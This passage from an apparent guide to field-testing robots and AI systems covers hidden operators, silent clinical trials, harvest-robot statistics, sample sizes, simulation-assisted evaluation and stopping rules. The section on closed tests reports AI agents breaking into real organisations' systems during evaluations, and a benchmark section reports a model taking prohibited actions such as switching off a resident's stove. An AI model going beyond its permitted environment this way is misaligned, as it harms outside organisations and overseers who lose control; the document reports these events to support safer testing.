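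People reacted differently when the team temporarily moved the robots to a triangular traffic island, where many complained that the robots were dangerous. The island was open enough for a robot, but it had a subway entrance in the middle and several pharmacies nearby, and the robots disturbed the routes people habitually took across it. Watching pedestrians for a few hours might have revealed those routes, though probably not how strongly people would object.

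The barrel robots got stuck on stony ground. The builders had mounted the drive wheels exactly in the centre so that a robot could spin on the spot, but when the small wheels at the front and back ran into stones, they lifted the drive wheels. Moving the drive wheels would have meant rearranging the electronics and drilling new holes in the metal frame, so the operators used one robot to push the other free. This also preserved the impression that the robots were autonomous, and the team later added the technique to its written procedure.

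Early testing also exposed a more dangerous fault. If a robot left radio range before it received the command to stop, its motor controller kept carrying out the previous command. The team added a watchdog, a timer on the controller that shuts down the motors after one second without a signal.

Bu and colleagues conclude that researchers should go into the field long before they have a working robot, if necessary with a cardboard model held together by tape. Langedijk and colleagues advise building a realistic copy of the site in the laboratory and running the robot there until it works without problems. Neither team compared the two approaches, and each suits different circumstances. Testing with a cardboard barrel on wheels would have revealed the stones in an afternoon at almost no cost. A half-working machine among frail residents could hurt someone, and it would exhaust the patience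 of staff whose help the team needs later. It therefore makes sense to take crude models out early to test shape, size and ground, and to bring the complete robot only after it has passed its laboratory tests. Langedijk and colleagues' experience also supports early visits, because their laboratory studies had not prepared them for many of the problems they met.

### What a hidden operator conceals

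In the canteen and concert hall, Langedijk and colleagues recorded about 200 interactions over three lunches and four afternoon or evening events. Two operators worked from a balcony. One drove the robot and the other chose its lines from a prepared set of greetings, offers, jokes and farewells.

This was enough to expose several design faults without the team having to rely on the robot's own navigation or conversation. The robot's voice was too quiet once a crowd had gathered. Guests put used glasses back on the tray among the clean ones, and some tried to tell the robot that its tray was empty. In the care homes, the researchers had expected no trouble with the voice because it sounded natural to them, but they often had to repeat every sentence for the residents. When the robot guided a resident through the Danish home, its loudspeakers faced forwards, away from the resident walking behind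 it.

These tests could not show whether the robot would manage without an operator. An operator on a balcony can see a child running towards the robot from behind, guess what a half-heard remark means and recognise that a group wants to be left in peace. If such a robot serves 95% of the guests who want a drink, the figure reflects the skill of the person controlling it. This is even clearer with the New York barrels, because their operators did all the planning and steering.

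Designers can narrow this gap by seating the operator in a closed room with only the robot's cameras and microphones, allowing only the commands that the software will have, and adding the delay that they expect from it. They can also have the operator pretend to misunderstand a fixed share of requests, chosen at random, to see how people cope with errors. The prepared lines in the concert hall limited what the operators could do, but they still had a view from the balcony that the robot lacked. Whenever an operator uses knowledge that the machine would not have, the team should write it down so that the engineers know what they still have to build.

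Langedijk and colleagues worry that tests with hidden operators also give the public a false idea of what robots can do. The concert guests never learned that people were controlling the robot. In the German home, the operators sat in plain view, and one participant asked how he was supposed to trust the robot if its operator did not trust it.

### A sepsis alarm that nobody saw

Once real software exists, a team can run it in shadow mode. Medical researchers often call this a silent trial, as in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*.

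Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in two emergency departments in San Diego. An older program, COMPOSER, calculates a risk score every hour from measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results.

1. If the score is above 0.75, it sends an alert.
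2. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the doctors' notes for symptoms, and a calculator uses them to rank 19 possible conditions by likelihood.
3. In those uncertain cases, it sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

The researchers adjusted the system using records from September 2023 and checked it on records from October to December. They then ran it on live data from 1 May to 15 June 2024 with the alerts hidden from the nurses. The live test covered 754 emergency visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis.

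| | Stored records | Live data, alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis whom the new system flagged | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| New system's alerts that were correct | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| Older program's alerts that were correct | 22.6% | 25.1% |

On the live data, the older program and the new system would each have caught about 98 of the 139 patients with sepsis. By the study's way of counting, the older program would have raised false alarms for about 290 other patients, compared with about 70 for the new system.

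Doctors finish their notes gradually, so a system working in real time has to read incomplete ones. Stored records could not show whether this matters, but in the live test it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because the study included only patients whom the older program had scored above 0.5 at least once, so it did not count a septic patient who never reached that score as a miss. For a patient without sepsis, it counted a false alarm only if severe sepsis came first in the ranking, although a place in the top five could trigger an alert. Nurses would therefore probably see more false alarms than the table shows. The same rules applied in both periods, so the comparison between stored and live data is still valid.

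Since nobody saw the alerts, the test could not show whether they would help. Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues infer that most patients in this group would have benefited from an alert. This is plausible, but both doctors co-wrote the study, and the patients' own doctors may have already suspected the infection. The researchers had also developed the system in the same hospital group, so the result shows that it kept working there a few months later, which is easier than working in another city.

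Shadow mode can serve either prototyping or evaluation. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a test in Britain's National Health Service whose findings helped the hospital choose the program's settings and prepare its safety documents. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* instead recommends a silent evaluation with a locked model, which nobody changes during the test, to measure missing data, delays and the number of alerts. A team can do both if it chooses the settings in one period and checks them in a later one.

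A longer run can also reveal gradual changes. At London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, researchers hid a program's predictions of how long children would stay and compared them with the actual stays for 1,052 admissions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* groups the results by month over half a year, which would expose a decline that a single average could mask. There is no standard way to run such tests yet. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that researchers use different terms and report different things, and that formal guidance is missing. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project that is writing guidelines.

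### Handing over part of the work

In supervised partial operation, people begin to use the system's outputs but check them or keep the harder tasks for themselves. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a pilot in which 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used a language model with ten fixed prompts for routine writing. Their median quality rating was 9.5 for its translations of reports and 6.0 for the conclusions it drafted. The ratings for ease of editing were 10.0 and 5.0. A hospital could reasonably start with translation and leave the conclusions to the radiologists. Because these ratings are opinions, and readers may miss an error in a fluent translation, someone should also check a sample of the translations against the originals.

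If supervisors rarely correct a system, it may be working well enough to move to the next stage of testing, or the supervisors may have stopped paying attention. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes this point about programs that calculate patients' risks, where close agreement between the program and its users can reflect either appropriate or excessive reliance. Having a second person check some of the approved outputs without seeing the first person's decision can help distinguish these cases.

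For features that directly influence what users do, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. For example, a team might decide to stop the rollout if two wrong doses reach a nurse in one week. Without such a criterion, a team that has worked for months on a system will be tempted to explain away each failure.

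### Vegebot in the lettuce field

Vegebot, a lettuce-harvesting robot, went through more than 15 rounds of redesign and field testing between 2016 and 2018. A person pushed it along the rows and clicked on each lettuce to be picked. A robot arm then lowered a cutting tool over the lettuce until the tool pressed against the ground, gripped the head, cut the stalk and lifted the lettuce out.

Testing in the field led to design changes that laboratory testing had not. The first method of locating a lettuce relied on careful measurements of the camera's position. It worked well indoors, but in the field, knocks shifted the camera and caused errors of up to 10 cm, but the tool had to be within about 2 cm of the lettuce's centre. The team replaced this method with a quick procedure in which the robot recalibrated itself using markers on the tool. The cutter also went through several versions. A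 rotary motor hacked at the stalks and an electric piston was too slow for a clean cut, so the team settled on a blade driven by compressed air.

Birrell and colleagues ran the final test of their lettuce-harvesting robot in May 2018, in a Cambridgeshire field with 69 lettuces. They report that the vision system found 91% of the lettuces it should have found. The robot tried to pick 60 and succeeded with 31. Almost all the failures happened because the 8 kg cutting tool was too heavy for the arm. Buyers would have rejected 38% of the harvested lettuces, mostly because the blade had cut too close to the head, although only two were inedible. The average cycle took 31.7 seconds, while a worker needs less than 10.

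The published "harvest success", however, is 88%. It depends on which lettuces belong in the calculation.

| What the rate describes | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lettuces picked, out of all those in the test | 31 of 69 | 45% |
| Lettuces picked, out of those the robot tried to pick | 31 of 60 | 52% |
| Saleable lettuces, out of those the robot tried to pick | about 19 of 60 | 32% |
| Lettuces picked, leaving out those the arm physically could not pick | 31 of 32 | 97% |
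| Published harvest success | 97% × 91% detection | 88% |

Birrell and colleagues explain the exclusions openly, and for their purpose the 97% is the most useful number in the table. It shows that the cutting tool works when the arm can carry it, so the engineers should build a lighter tool or buy a stronger arm. Either change should also make the robot faster, because gripping and cutting took only 2 seconds of the cycle and the heavy tool slowed down most of the rest. A farmer deciding whether to buy the robot would need the 32%, which includes the failures caused by the weak arm.

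Vegebot was about as fast as other research machines of its time, but its damage rate was unusually high. *Recognition and Localization Methods for Vision-Based Fruit Picking Robots*, a 2020 review, cites a survey of 50 earlier harvesting robots that on average harvested 66% of the crop and damaged 5%. The average cycle time in 2014 was 33 seconds. By 2020, *Agricultural Robotics for Field Operations* listed strawberry pickers that took about 8 seconds per fruit. These figures are too old to show how well today's harvesters work, and they cover crops that are easier or harder to pick than lettuce. A grower considering a current machine should ask for its detection rate, saleable harvest, damage rate and cycle time, all measured on the same crop and with every attempt included.

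### Freezing the version

Vegebot's final test also took place at the same kind of site the robot had been tuned for, which is a common error. The team had already visited fields in Cambridgeshire more than ten times, harvested well over 300 lettuces and adjusted the robot after each round. The result is reasonable evidence of how the robot would perform in another field in the county, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on a farm with different soil or another variety of lettuce.

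Choosing the best version can inflate a result even if the site never changes. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a robot, each of which would succeed 70% of the time in the long run, and gives each version 20 attempts. The chance that a particular version succeeds at least 17 times, for a score of 85% or more, is about 10.7%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰ ≈ 68%

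The team will therefore probably find a version that seems to succeed at least 85% of the time, even if none of the team's changes made a difference. In new attempts, that version's success rate would fall back towards 70%, so the formal trial needs a frozen version and new attempts, preferably at sites the team did not use for development.

Everything that could affect the result has to stay fixed during the trial. For a robot, this includes the hardware, software, maps and speed limits. For a language model, it includes the exact model version, the prompts, the documents it can search and the thresholds for alerts. The instructions for human supervisors also have to stay fixed, because a supervisor who learns to step in earlier can improve the results as much as new software.

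Some researchers consider this approach outdated. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* cites an argument by Rosenthal and colleagues that testing a fixed medical model once is increasingly unrealistic, because AI systems keep changing after deployment. They propose allowing updates while a continuing trial monitors them. They are right that one result cannot establish how every later version will perform. But a continuing trial has to record which version produced which result, or it will produce a meaningless average, as happened with the restaurant robot. A practical compromise is to freeze the system for the weeks the trial takes, and to run each later version in shadow mode before it replaces the old one. If a dangerous fault appears during the trial, the team should stop, repair it and start the count again.

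People at a site may also change how they behave while the system stays the same. A novelty effect is a reaction to a system's newness that fades as people get used to it, and it can raise or lower early use. Some residents of the German care home hesitated to use the robot's touch screen at first and became more comfortable with time, so a one-day test would have underestimated how much they would use it. In a restaurant, guests may order an extra drink just to watch the robot bring it. If the robot delivers 60 drinks a day in the first week, 38 in the second and 30 in each of the next two, the four-week average is about 40, but the owner should plan for 30.

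Teams can deal with this by plotting the results week by week and deciding before the trial how long a settling-in period to leave out. They also need a site where the same people return. Bu and colleagues recommend a local plaza for studying how people adapt to a robot, because regulars encounter it repeatedly, and a tourist plaza for testing it on a wide variety of people. Even at a new site, some people may already know the robot. When the barrels appeared in a different part of New York a year after their first deployment, some passers-by recognised them, and the team kept journalists away until the last day of the study.

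## Choosing the claim, the places and the number of trials

After freezing a version of its system, a team has to decide what the formal trial should establish, where to run it and how many attempts to make. The team can run the whole trial in one customer's kitchen if its claim is only about that kitchen, but it has to test in many homes to support a claim about homes in general.

### Writing a claim that can fail

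A testable claim states the system's version, the task, the operating conditions, the criterion for success and the threshold. Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that clears away dishes. The claim "Our robot can tidy kitchens" is not testable, because a single success in any kitchen would support it and no failure would refute it.

| Part of the claim | Too vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Our robot | Model B with software 2.3, unchanged during the trial |
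| Task | Tidies the kitchen | Moves four dishes from the worktop into the sink |
| Operating conditions | Ordinary homes | Occupied flats in Leeds, with the lights on and the sink empty |
| Success criterion | Does a good job | All four dishes in the sink within five minutes, nothing broken, no intervention |
| Threshold | Works reliably | At least 80% of attempts |

The success criterion usually needs the most thought. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot washing a cup. The robot can make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty, so somebody has to check that the cup is clean.

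A criterion should also list what must not happen. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 20 household tasks in which an AI model controls a simulated robot and the devices around it. In one task, a pan of oil is overheating. The model passes only if the stove is off, the resident knows about the problem, the pan never caught fire and nobody called the emergency services needlessly. The simulation runs to a fixed time even if the model stops early, so that a model can't pass by stopping just before the oil ignites.

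Some testers give partial credit, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) did in *π0.5* for the household-robot policy of the same name from the US company Physical Intelligence. In the drawer task, the robot earns one point each for picking up an item, opening the drawer, putting the item inside and closing the drawer. A robot that never closes the drawer can therefore score 75% without ever completing the task. Partial credit helps engineers find the weak step, but a buyer also needs to know how often the robot completes the whole task.

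The two measures can even give opposite results. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on simulated table-top tasks. The model completed 29.7% of attempts at simple tasks and 13.5% at complex ones, but its average partial score was higher on the complex tasks (0.44 out of 1, against 0.39).

The team also needs a rule for abandoned attempts. Black and colleagues removed some attempts that they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. A team can reasonably remove an attempt because the building lost power, but not because the robot broke down. Leaving out breakdowns inflates the success rate, just as leaving out the lettuces that Vegebot's arm could not pick would.

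### Choosing the places

To estimate how often a robot will succeed in its customers' homes, the team should draw homes at random from a list of those customers. Employees' homes are easier to get access to, but they may be newer or tidier than most, and their owners may prepare them for the robot. Some selected households will refuse, and the team should report how many.

Stratified sampling divides the list into groups and draws some homes from each. This ensures that a small group gets enough homes to measure. Suppose 70% of customers live in flats and 30% in houses, and the team visits 20 homes of each kind. If the robot succeeds in 80% of attempts in flats and 50% in houses, the estimate for all customers is

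0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

A plain average over the 40 homes would give 65%, which overweights houses because they make up half the sample but less than a third of the customers.

Teams should also choose some sites because they expect trouble there, such as a dark kitchen or one with unusual drawer handles. These sites are good for finding faults, but their results should be reported separately because they would distort the average. Choosing sites for variety can also distort it. ElMallah and colleagues selected 2,100 floor plans from a collection of Swiss apartments, favouring plans that differed from those already picked. This covers more layouts than a random draw of the same size, but it overrepresents rare layouts, so the average does not represent Swiss apartments.

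Some sites must stay out of development, so engineers should not use them to collect training data, adjust settings or choose between versions. The team should draw these sites before development begins and give the list to someone who does not build the robot, because it can be hard to work out later what was new to the system.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes this problem with π0.7, a later model from the same company. With step-by-step coaching, a robot running π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some material from a public dataset. But a video in that dataset shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside, almost the same task. The company concedes that its training data is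 so large and varied that it can hardly tell which tasks are new, but argues that this makes no difference in practice. That may be true for customers whose tasks resemble the training data, but a customer with an unusual kitchen needs to know how well the robot handles tasks that don't.

Homes are easier to hold back than skills, because a team can check whether it ever collected data at an address. Once the engineers fix a fault they found in a held-back home, that home becomes a development site, and the next formal trial needs a new held-back home.

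### What a success rate can show

A robot that succeeds in eight of ten attempts has an observed success rate of 80%, but its long-run rate could be quite different. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the long-run rate.

The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are

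[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this gives 0.717 ± 0.227, or about 49% to 94%. The robot might fail half the time or almost never.

| Successes | Trials | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 16 | 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 32 | 40 | 65% to 90% |
| 80 | 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 | 400 | 76% to 84% |

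*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) states that most robotics studies report success rates from few trials, such as 20 to 40. At an observed success rate of 80%, the confidence interval is 34 percentage points wide with 20 trials and 24 points wide with 40. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials.

To support a claim of "at least 80%", the whole interval should lie above 80%. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts has an observed rate of 90%, but its interval starts at 70%, so the trial has not established the claim. With 90 successes in 100 attempts the interval starts at 83%, which is enough. (If a robot has not failed at all, engineers usually calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, as the section on automated driving explains.)

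Comparing two systems takes even more trials, because both rates are uncertain. The team first chooses a significance level, the chance it will accept of declaring a difference when there is none, and a power, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With 5% significance and 80% power, the number of trials per system is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

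where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 independent trials per system, or 712 in all. Telling 60% from 80% takes about 82 per system, and 60% from 90% about 32. Badithela and colleagues report that researchers typically compare robot policies with 20 to 30 real trials, which is enough only for very large differences. The people who score such a comparison should also not know which policy is running, a precaution that belongs to the section on comparing robot systems.

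### Why repeated trials in one place count for less

These formulas assume that the trials are independent. Attempts in the same kitchen are not, because they share the same lighting, worktop and drawer handles. If the robot cannot grip one of those handles, it will fail at that drawer every time, so the team learns little from many repeated attempts.

The correlation within a place, ρ, measures how alike such outcomes are. It is 0 if attempts in the same home are no more alike than attempts in different homes, and 1 if every attempt in a home has the same outcome. Let σ² be the variance of a single trial, and suppose the robot makes m attempts in each home. If the attempts were independent, the variance of the number of successes in one home would be mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attempts, which makes the variance

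mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of trials by it gives the equivalent number of independent trials. The table shows this number for 200 trials at ρ = 0.2, with the approximate 95% interval if the robot succeeds in 80% of the trials.

| Homes | Trials in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval |
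|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 40 | 5 | 1.8 | 111 | 72% to 86% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.8 | 42 | 66% to 89% |
| 1 | 200 | 40.8 | 5 | 37% to 96% |

More attempts in the same homes soon add little information. However long the study runs, the equivalent number of independent trials cannot exceed the number of homes divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.2, ten homes give the equivalent of at most 50 independent trials.

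Visiting a new home also costs more than making another attempt in the current one. If preparing a home costs H and each attempt costs T, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most economical number of attempts per home:

m = √[(H/T) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a home costs $500 to prepare, an attempt costs $20 and ρ is 0.2, the team should make about ten attempts in each home and spend the rest of its budget on further homes.

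The team has to estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier trial in several places, because it can't tell from one home how much homes differ. A simple alternative is to calculate one success rate per home and base the interval on how much those rates vary. With three homes, the calculation uses only three numbers, so the team can easily see how few places it has visited.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

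Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5 show what researchers can learn from testing in a small number of real homes. Each robot had two arms on a wheeled base. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and pictures from the web.

Black and colleagues tested the robots in three real homes that were absent from the training data. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothing in a laundry basket. The training data contained the same kinds of task, so only the homes and their objects were new. The robots attempted each task ten times in each home, and many tasks took two to five minutes.

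The paper plots the average partial score for each task and home and concludes that the robots consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in every home. It also reports problems, including unfamiliar drawer handles, an arm that hid a spill from the camera, and a robot that opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

Ten attempts at a task in each of three homes make 30 attempts, but at ρ = 0.2 they would give only about as much information as 11 independent attempts. More attempts in the same homes could never raise that number above 15. The tests are good evidence that the robots can work in a home they have never seen, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed in another new home.

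More detailed figures come from mock kitchens and bedrooms, which the researchers used for repeatable comparisons. In one test, the robot had to pick a named object out of five and move it to a drawer or sink. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), gives a success rate of 83% for familiar kinds of object and 94% for kinds absent from the training data, such as a funnel and safety goggles. The robot had to put all the unfamiliar objects in a drawer but some of the familiar ones in a sink, so the higher rate does not mean that unfamiliar objects were easier. The announcement describes the 83% as a result for full cleaning tasks, but the paper describes the simpler task of moving one object.

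To measure the effect of training in more places, the researchers then trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in the mock homes. They gave each version the same number of distinct training samples, so the comparison measured the effect of more varied places rather than more data. Average performance generally improved with more locations.

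For comparison, they also trained a version on data from the test homes, and the version trained on 104 other locations performed about as well. This suggests that 104 locations had removed most of the disadvantage of being in a new home. This kind of control is worth copying because it separates unfamiliarity from other causes of failure. If a robot still cannot open the drawer in a kitchen where it has trained, adding more training kitchens may not help. Both versions also needed the data from other sources, without which they performed significantly worse.

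The claim "about as well" rests on a standard evaluation of 40 attempts per version, ten at each of four tasks. With 40 independent pass-or-fail trials per version, one can reliably distinguish a success rate of 80% from 50%, but not from 70%. Partial scores may be somewhat more sensitive than pass-or-fail results, but attempts in the same room are less informative than independent ones. The evaluation could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

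π0.5 later had much lower success rates on other tasks. Yang and colleagues found that it completed 28.0% of attempts across their 120 simulated table-top tasks, the best result among the five models they tested (the next best completed 15.5%). Its success rate ranged from 65.7% on tasks that involved counting to 10.0% on those that depended on how an object is meant to be used. The 28.0% does not contradict the earlier tests, because the policies were trained on a different set of real robot recordings and the tasks did not take place in homes, but it does show that a success rate means little without its operating conditions.

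### One simulated house and ten others

ElMallah and colleagues ran most of their experiments in one simulated house they had designed by hand. To check whether the results held elsewhere, they tested one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, in ten more simulated homes based on real floor plans. Gemma attempted each suitable task once in each home.

Gemma passed 73 of 174 attempts, or 42.0%. If every task had turned out as it did in the main house, it would have passed 105, or 60.3%. It failed 40 attempts at tasks it had passed in the main house and passed 8 at tasks it had failed there.

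| Type of task | Attempts in the ten homes | Expected from the main house | Passed in the ten homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards, such as smoke and leaks | 68 | 70.6% | 47.1% |
| Residents' requests | 60 | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| People at the door | 22 | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Falls and false fall alarms | 18 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Chores | 6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the new failures were serious. Gemma never took an action that a task prohibited during its main runs in the original house, but it took prohibited actions in 15 of its attempts in the other homes. It switched off the stove in seven of the eight homes where a resident's normal cooking set off the smoke alarm. It also had trouble in a dark office, where the object-detection software could not detect a mug.

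More runs under the same conditions in the main house would probably not have revealed this. Gemma attempted all 20 tasks there twice and got the same result both times on 19 of them. A team could have repeated the tasks a hundred times and measured the success rate in that house very precisely without learning anything about the other houses. But when the researchers changed the conditions in the main house, by withholding images or by showing the model what each action cost, Gemma interrupted the resident's cooking there too.

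A single house can also understate success. Gemma passed only 4 of 17 tasks in the worst of the ten homes and 10 of 19 in one of the best. It did better in the main house, passing 11 of 20, than in any of the ten, possibly because the researchers had designed that house for the benchmark. The 174 attempts cover only 20 different tasks, so a claim about housework in general would need a wider sample of tasks as well as homes.

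The 42% success rate leaves out attempts that may have been impossible. The researchers first ran a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation, and excluded the 17 of 191 suitable combinations of home and task that it could not complete. Excluding them makes sense for judging the model's decisions, but a customer might count all 17 as failures, which would lower the rate to 38%.

All of these homes were simulated. The simulation simplified the robot's movements, gave the object detector correct labels for whatever was clearly visible, and paused while the model generated its response. Real homes would add failures from slipping grips, wrong labels and slow responses. The study shows that one house can be a poor guide to others, but the size of the drop may differ for another model or a physical robot.

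### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, and a team can use them to narrow the interval around a real success rate. Pooling them with the real trials could bias the estimate, because the simulator may be easier or harder than the real setting. Badithela and colleagues correct for this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few reliable measurements with many less reliable predictions. The simplest version has four steps.

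1. Draw scenes at random from the operating conditions, for example different objects in different starting positions.
2. Run real trials in some of those scenes, and simulate the same scenes.
3. Simulate many additional scenes drawn in the same way.
4. Take the average result from the additional simulations and add the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired scenes.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 of 50 real trials (60%), and the simulated robot succeeds in 35 of the same 50 scenes (70%). In 1,000 additional simulated scenes it succeeds 72% of the time. The simulator was 10 points too optimistic in the paired scenes, so the estimate is

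72% + (60% − 70%) = 62%

How precise this is depends on how often the simulator predicts the correct outcome for each individual scene. The squared standard error is approximately

Var(real − simulated)/50 + Var(simulated)/1,000

The table uses the same success rates throughout and changes only the number of paired scenes in which the real and simulated outcomes differ.

| Method | Scenes with different outcomes | Approximate 95% margin |
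|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | – | ±13.6 points |
| Real and simulated trials | 5 of 50 | ±8.8 points |
| Real and simulated trials | 11 of 50 | ±13.0 points |
| Real and simulated trials | 15 of 50 | ±15.2 points |

A simulator that predicts the right outcome in 45 of 50 scenes is very useful. One that is right in 39 hardly helps, and if it is right in only 35, this simple method gives a wider interval than the real trials alone. Running a million simulations would not fix this, because the uncertainty comes from the 50 paired scenes. A constant bias does little harm because the correction removes it. But a simulator with exactly the right average is useless if it predicts failures in different scenes from the ones where the real system fails.

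Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a policy trained for a single task and on π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with varied objects and starting positions. It reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. In another of their examples, the simulation differed too much from reality to improve on real trials alone. Since a team may not know in advance how good its simulator is, they offer a cautious version that also calculates an interval from the real trials alone and divides the permitted 5% error between the two intervals. Without that adjustment, a team that published the narrower interval would be wrong more often than it claimed.

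The simulated scenes must cover the same range of places as the claim. A thousand arrangements of dishes in one simulated kitchen can narrow the interval for that kitchen, but not for kitchens in general. Covering many homes requires reconstructing each one, and Yang and colleagues cite about an hour per scene for methods that rebuild real scenes in a simulator. At that rate, 1,000 scenes would take 1,000 hours. If they saved only 25 real trials of five minutes each, running the trials would be faster, at about two hours in total.

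## Protecting people and outside systems during a test

A trial on a public street or in forty homes exposes people to an AI system whose faults nobody fully knows. After deciding where and how often to test, a team has to work out who could be harmed, how to protect them and when to stop the test.

### Who bears the risk

| Who | Usual protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled participants | Informed consent and the right to leave | The team can't warn them about dangers it has not foreseen |
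| Operators | Training, short shifts, an emergency stop | Attention fades when the machine rarely fails |
| Bystanders | Notices, a safety operator, insurance | They never agreed, and insurance pays only after the harm |
| Organisations that an AI agent can reach | Restricted permissions, such as read-only accounts and spending limits | A mistake in the restrictions affects outsiders who may not know about the test |

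Consent protects people only if they can refuse without losing anything, and a care-home resident who depends on the staff may find it hard to say no. Asking for consent also reintroduces the awareness and volunteering gaps in List's equation. If a test could do real harm, the team should accept both gaps, since the only way to remove them is to experiment on people without telling them.

Bystanders are harder to protect. Guests who see a notice on a restaurant door can avoid the robot by eating elsewhere, but people who see one on a street have much less choice. Anyone using the subway entrance on the New York traffic island had to pass the robot rubbish barrels, and the researchers asked for consent only afterwards. Consent given afterwards can reasonably cover the use of an interview, but it cannot authorise a risk the person has already been exposed to.

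A safety operator, who watches the machine and can take over, protects people nearby only while paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the operator had been looking at her phone. The Board also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. A team can reduce this risk by checking where operators look and limiting the machine's speed, which helps even when the operator misses the danger.

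### Closed tests that reach the outside world

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during evaluations. The tests were meant to be closed, but they became unplanned field tests involving organisations that had not agreed to take part.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering most work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once the company was confident in additional safeguards. Both companies also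 promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

A pause ends the immediate exposure, but the second OpenAI incident suggests that it does little to prevent another. A team testing agents should therefore assume that its restrictions may fail. Before the first trial, it should list the outside systems an agent could reach if the restrictions failed, decide who would contact their owners, and make sure somebody can shut down every agent at once.

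### Writing the stopping rule

For severe harm, the rule that a team writes before the trial can be to stop after the first injury or the first near miss that could have caused one. For minor events, the rule needs to allow a limited number, because even an acceptable machine will cause a few.

Suppose a restaurant accepts that its robot will lightly bump into something on 1% of deliveries, but would want to stop the test if the true rate were 5%. The table shows how different limits would work over the first 100 deliveries, assuming the bumps are independent.

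| Stop when the count reaches | Chance of stopping an acceptable robot (1%) | Chance of stopping a bad robot (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bumps | 26% | 96% |
| 3 bumps | 8% | 88% |
| 4 bumps | 2% | 74% |

A limit of three seems sensible here, since an unnecessary stop wastes an afternoon, while a bad robot may spill hot soup on someone. The team can stop at the third bump without changing these chances, because the count never goes down. The limit depends on someone recording every bump as it happens, which the next section covers.

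The rule should also name who can restart the trial and what they must see first, such as a diagnosis of the fault and a successful laboratory repeat of the situation in which the machine failed. Ideally, this person does not work for the team that built the machine. The count of successes starts again after a repair, but the team should still publish the results up to the stop, because leaving them out would hide the most important failures.

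### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and cars. The text in the ETO AGORA archive exempts testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company can develop a recruitment program on old applications under this exemption, but the exemption no longer applies once the company tries the program on job seekers.

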